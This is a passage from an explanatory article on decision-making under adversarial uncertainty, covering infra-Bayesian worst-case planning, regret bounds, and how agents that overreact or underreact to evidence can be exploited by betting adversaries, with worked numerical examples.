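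Holding the right prior is not enough either. A driver whose prior is 62.5% regards all the choices as equally good, so has no reason to prefer the coin toss. Yet, as in the inspection game, only randomising protects against an opponent who can predict the choice. A Bayesian could represent that opponent by treating the mine's location as dependent on the driver's own strategy, but that again requires the right model of the opponent.

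### The worst case over a set of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, lets an agent use partial knowledge of this kind. Instead of a single probability distribution, the agent has a set C of distributions. It chooses the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over P in C of E_P[U(π)].

The agent calculates each policy's expected utility under the distribution in C that is worst for that policy, then picks the policy with the highest result. When C contains one distribution, this rule is ordinary expected-utility maximisation. When C contains every distribution, it is the driver's worst-case rule.

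Suppose the driver knows only that the probability of a mine on the short road is between 20% and 50%. The short road then takes at most 5 hours on average and the long road at most 9.4, so the driver should take the short road. If the range included 62.5%, the rule would recommend the coin toss.

This relaxes the realizability assumption, because a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, a buyer might learn that machines certified by one laboratory are safe, without any theory of how manufacturers choose what to offer. The buyer's set would contain every way of behaving that is open to the manufacturers and consistent with the certificates. But the true behaviour still has to fall within the set. If the opponent can always mine the short road, the driver who trusted the 20% to 50% range will take 9 hours every time.

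Learning is also more complicated, because an agent that updated each distribution by Bayes' rule and took the worst case again could abandon a plan that was best at the start. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. One is a weight that reflects how well the distribution predicted the evidence, and the other records the utility the agent would have expected if the evidence had come out differently.

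*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies an agent that does not know which of many possible sets of probability distributions is correct. On each round, an opponent who remembers everything so far may pick any distribution from the correct set. The paper bounds the agent's regret, which here means how far it falls short of what it could have guaranteed by knowing the set from the start. For suitable classes of problems, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The results cover learning from rewards that depend linearly on the agent's choices and in small environments with a finite list of states. They do not address how much computation the agent would need.

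Low regret by this measure can still mean a poor result, because the measure compares the result with a guarantee. If nobody is targeting the driver and the mine is on the short road 20% of the time, always taking the short road takes 2.6 hours on average. The driver who tosses a coin still takes 6 hours, but has no regret relative to the worst case.

*Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* gives a more extreme example of such losses, for an agent that maximises the lowest score across many utility functions. Suppose one of a trillion trillion variables would cause serious harm if it became negative, and the agent doesn't know which. The agent treats all of them as dangerous, so if one is already negative, it may give up almost everything else of value for a tiny chance of fixing it. An infra-Bayesian agent can limit these losses by narrowing its set of distributions, but an adversary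 might bring about any distribution it removes.

### Reacting too much or too little

An agent may also have a reasonable prior but update it badly. In *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024), von Beringe and Whitmeyer study an adversary who offers bets to an agent that does not follow Bayes' rule exactly. They find that an agent who overreacts to evidence can lose without limit, while one who underreacts cannot be exploited.

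Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50%. The agent sees evidence that should move its estimate to 60% or 40%, but it overreacts and moves to 80% or 20%. The adversary offers two bets, one on the event and one against it. Each wins 1 point if correct and loses 3 if wrong. After evidence for the event, the agent expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 from betting on it, but the true expected result is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. After evidence against the event, the agent expects the same gain from the other bet and has the same expected loss. The adversary does not need to know what the agent saw. If it multiplies the stakes by 1,000, the expected loss rises to 600.

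An agent that moves in the right direction but not far enough is safe for the following reason:

1. Before seeing the evidence, the agent would have some favourite among the bets, or would refuse them all. By its prior, this favourite is worth at least 0.
2. After seeing the evidence, the agent switches to another bet only if the new bet looks at least as good as the old favourite.
3. The correct belief lies further from the prior in the same direction. The new bet's advantage grows in that direction, so the switch is at least as good as the agent thinks.
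4. Averaged over all the evidence it might see, the agent therefore does at least as well as by keeping its old favourite, which was worth at least 0.

This makes it safer to give doubtful evidence too little weight than too much, as the agent did when it counted 25 false votes as if they came from honest people.

An agent that underreacts to evidence is protected only if its prior is correct and the adversary has to offer the same bets whatever the agent saw. Suppose the evidence should raise the probability of an event to 80%, but the agent moves only to 60%. An adversary who has seen the same evidence can offer the agent a single bet that wins 2 points if the event doesn't happen and loses 1 if it does. The agent expects to gain 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points and accepts, but at the correct probability it loses 0.4 on average.
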